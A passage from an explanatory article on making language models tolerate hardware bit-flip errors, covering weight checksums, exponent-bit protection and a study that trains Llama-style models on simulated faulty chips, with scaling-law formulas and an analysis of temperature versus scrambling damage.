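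The signatures take up only 0.05% more storage, but checking them at every decode step more than doubled the time per token in Qwen2.5-7B, because each step already reads all the weights from memory and the check reads them again. Since memory faults persist, a program could instead check the weights every few minutes and, if a check fails, regenerate any answers produced since the last successful one.

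Protecting only the bits where errors do the most damage adds less overhead than checking everything. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines protection of the exponent bits with fine-tuning that teaches the model to correct errors. Compared with the unprotected models, BERT, an older language model, lost 9.27 fewer points of accuracy on the SST-2 sentiment test, and GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text improved by 36.35 points. Both models are small by current standards.

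The top exponent bit may not need redundancy. It is always 0 in a number smaller than 2, so in a matrix with no larger weights the program could set it to 0 whenever it loads a weight. Storing two extra copies of the bit and taking a majority vote would instead add 12.5% to the size of a 16-bit model. Setting the bit to 0 would remove the most harmful kind of random flip, though not the moderate errors in critical weights that *SBFA* found.

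### Training with faults

Most of these methods protect an already trained model. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of Llama-style models, with between 7.9 million and 930 million parameters, on simulated faulty hardware from the start.

The simulated chip saves energy by running at a low voltage and checks its own arithmetic using remainders. For example, 12 and 9 leave remainders of 5 and 2 when divided by 7. Multiplying those remainders gives 10, which leaves 3, and the correct product, 108, also leaves 3. If a bit flip turns 108 into 236, the remainder is 5 and the check fails. The chip tests its running sum after every four products and discards those four if the test fails, so a detected error of any size has the same effect as leaving out four products.

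The researchers simulated this by setting random blocks of four numbers to zero in the attention and feed-forward products, with a probability $p$ of up to 0.2. They drew new blocks for every sequence, so a model couldn't adapt to one fixed set of defects.

They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L=E+e^{\alpha_0-\alpha_1 n-\alpha_2 n^2}+e^{\beta_0-\beta_1 d},\qquad n=\ln\frac{N}{N_0},\quad d=\ln\frac{D}{D_0}$$

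$E$ is the loss that a larger model or more data cannot remove, and $N_0$ and $D_0$ are fixed at 40 million. The other coefficients depend on $p$. The standard law for fault-free models has $\alpha_2$ equal to zero, but with faults it was positive, so the loss fell faster as the models grew.

To express this as lost capacity, McCourt and colleagues calculate the size $\eta$ of a fault-free model that would perform equally well. With unlimited data and the same $E$, setting the two losses equal gives

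$$\ln\frac{\eta}{N}=-c_0-c_1n+c_2n^2,\qquad c_1=1-\frac{\alpha_1(p)}{\alpha_1(0)},\quad c_2=\frac{\alpha_2(p)}{\alpha_1(0)}$$

where $c_0$ depends on the two values of $\alpha_0$. The ratio $\eta/N$ is the share of the model that still does useful work. It first falls as models grow, reaches a minimum at $n=c_1/(2c_2)$, and then rises. If models protected themselves by storing more and more copies of the same information, the share should keep falling. McCourt and colleagues therefore suggest that the models learn something like an efficient error-correcting code, which needs only a fixed share of the capacity at any size. They have not yet looked for such a code inside the models.

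The curve can't keep rising forever, because the formula would eventually give a model with faults more useful capacity than a fault-free model of the same size. McCourt and colleagues add a correction for the possibility that faults raise $E$, but their models were too small to measure it. Depending on the size of this correction, the useful share could level off or fall to zero. They estimate that a test at around 100 billion parameters would take about 100 million GPU-hours. The six largest model sizes were also trained on at most 20 tokens per parameter, while smaller ones were trained on up to 320, so the evidence is thinnest where the curve rises.

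Training with faults also requires more data. Each additional token reduces the loss by less than in fault-free training, so the gap between the two widens as training gets longer.

Models trained without faults did very badly when faults occurred later. McCourt and colleagues tested this with a 50-million-parameter model, using eight random starting points for each amount of training data. Above a certain fault rate, models trained on more data performed worse than those trained on less. The researchers suggest that longer training produces more super weights, but did not test this. Their explanation is plausible because at $p = 0.05$ a model would lose any given super weight in one of every 20 sequences, along with about 5% of its other weights.

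They also split the damage to the model's predictions into two parts. Faults can raise the temperature $\tau$, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{a_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/\tau}}$$

Here $a_k$ is the logit of token $k$. With logits of 4 and 1, the first of two tokens has a probability of 95% at a temperature of 1 and 82% at a temperature of 2. Rescaling the logits would undo this change, and greedy decoding would choose the same token anyway. The second part, scrambling, changes the logits relative to one another, and no rescaling can repair it. If $P$ is the fault-free distribution, $Q$ the faulty one and $P^*$ the version of $P$ at the temperature that best matches $Q$, then

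$$D(Q|P)=D(Q|P^*)+D(P^*|P)$$

where $D$ measures the gap between two distributions. The first term is scrambling and the second is temperature. Models trained without faults suffered both as soon as faults appeared. Models trained with faults kept a steady temperature and almost all their capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one used in training.

The temperature result should be interpreted with care because McCourt and colleagues averaged the predictions over 1,000 random sets of faults before making the split. Suppose a model is certain of the right token in 80% of the runs and certain of a wrong one in the other 20%. The averaged probabilities are 80% and 20%, which looks like the effect of a higher temperature even though the model was certain in every run. A user who sees one run could get a confident wrong answer, and rescaling the logits would not help.

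These experiments don't show that a model can learn to tolerate large undetected errors. The simulated hardware turns every error into zeros, so the models never encountered a spike of 32,768 during training. Normalisation, softmax, the residual additions and the final matrix that produces the logits all ran without faults. A spike entering the residual stream would still dominate the next normalisation, and no one has tested whether training with zeros helps a model recover from such a spike.
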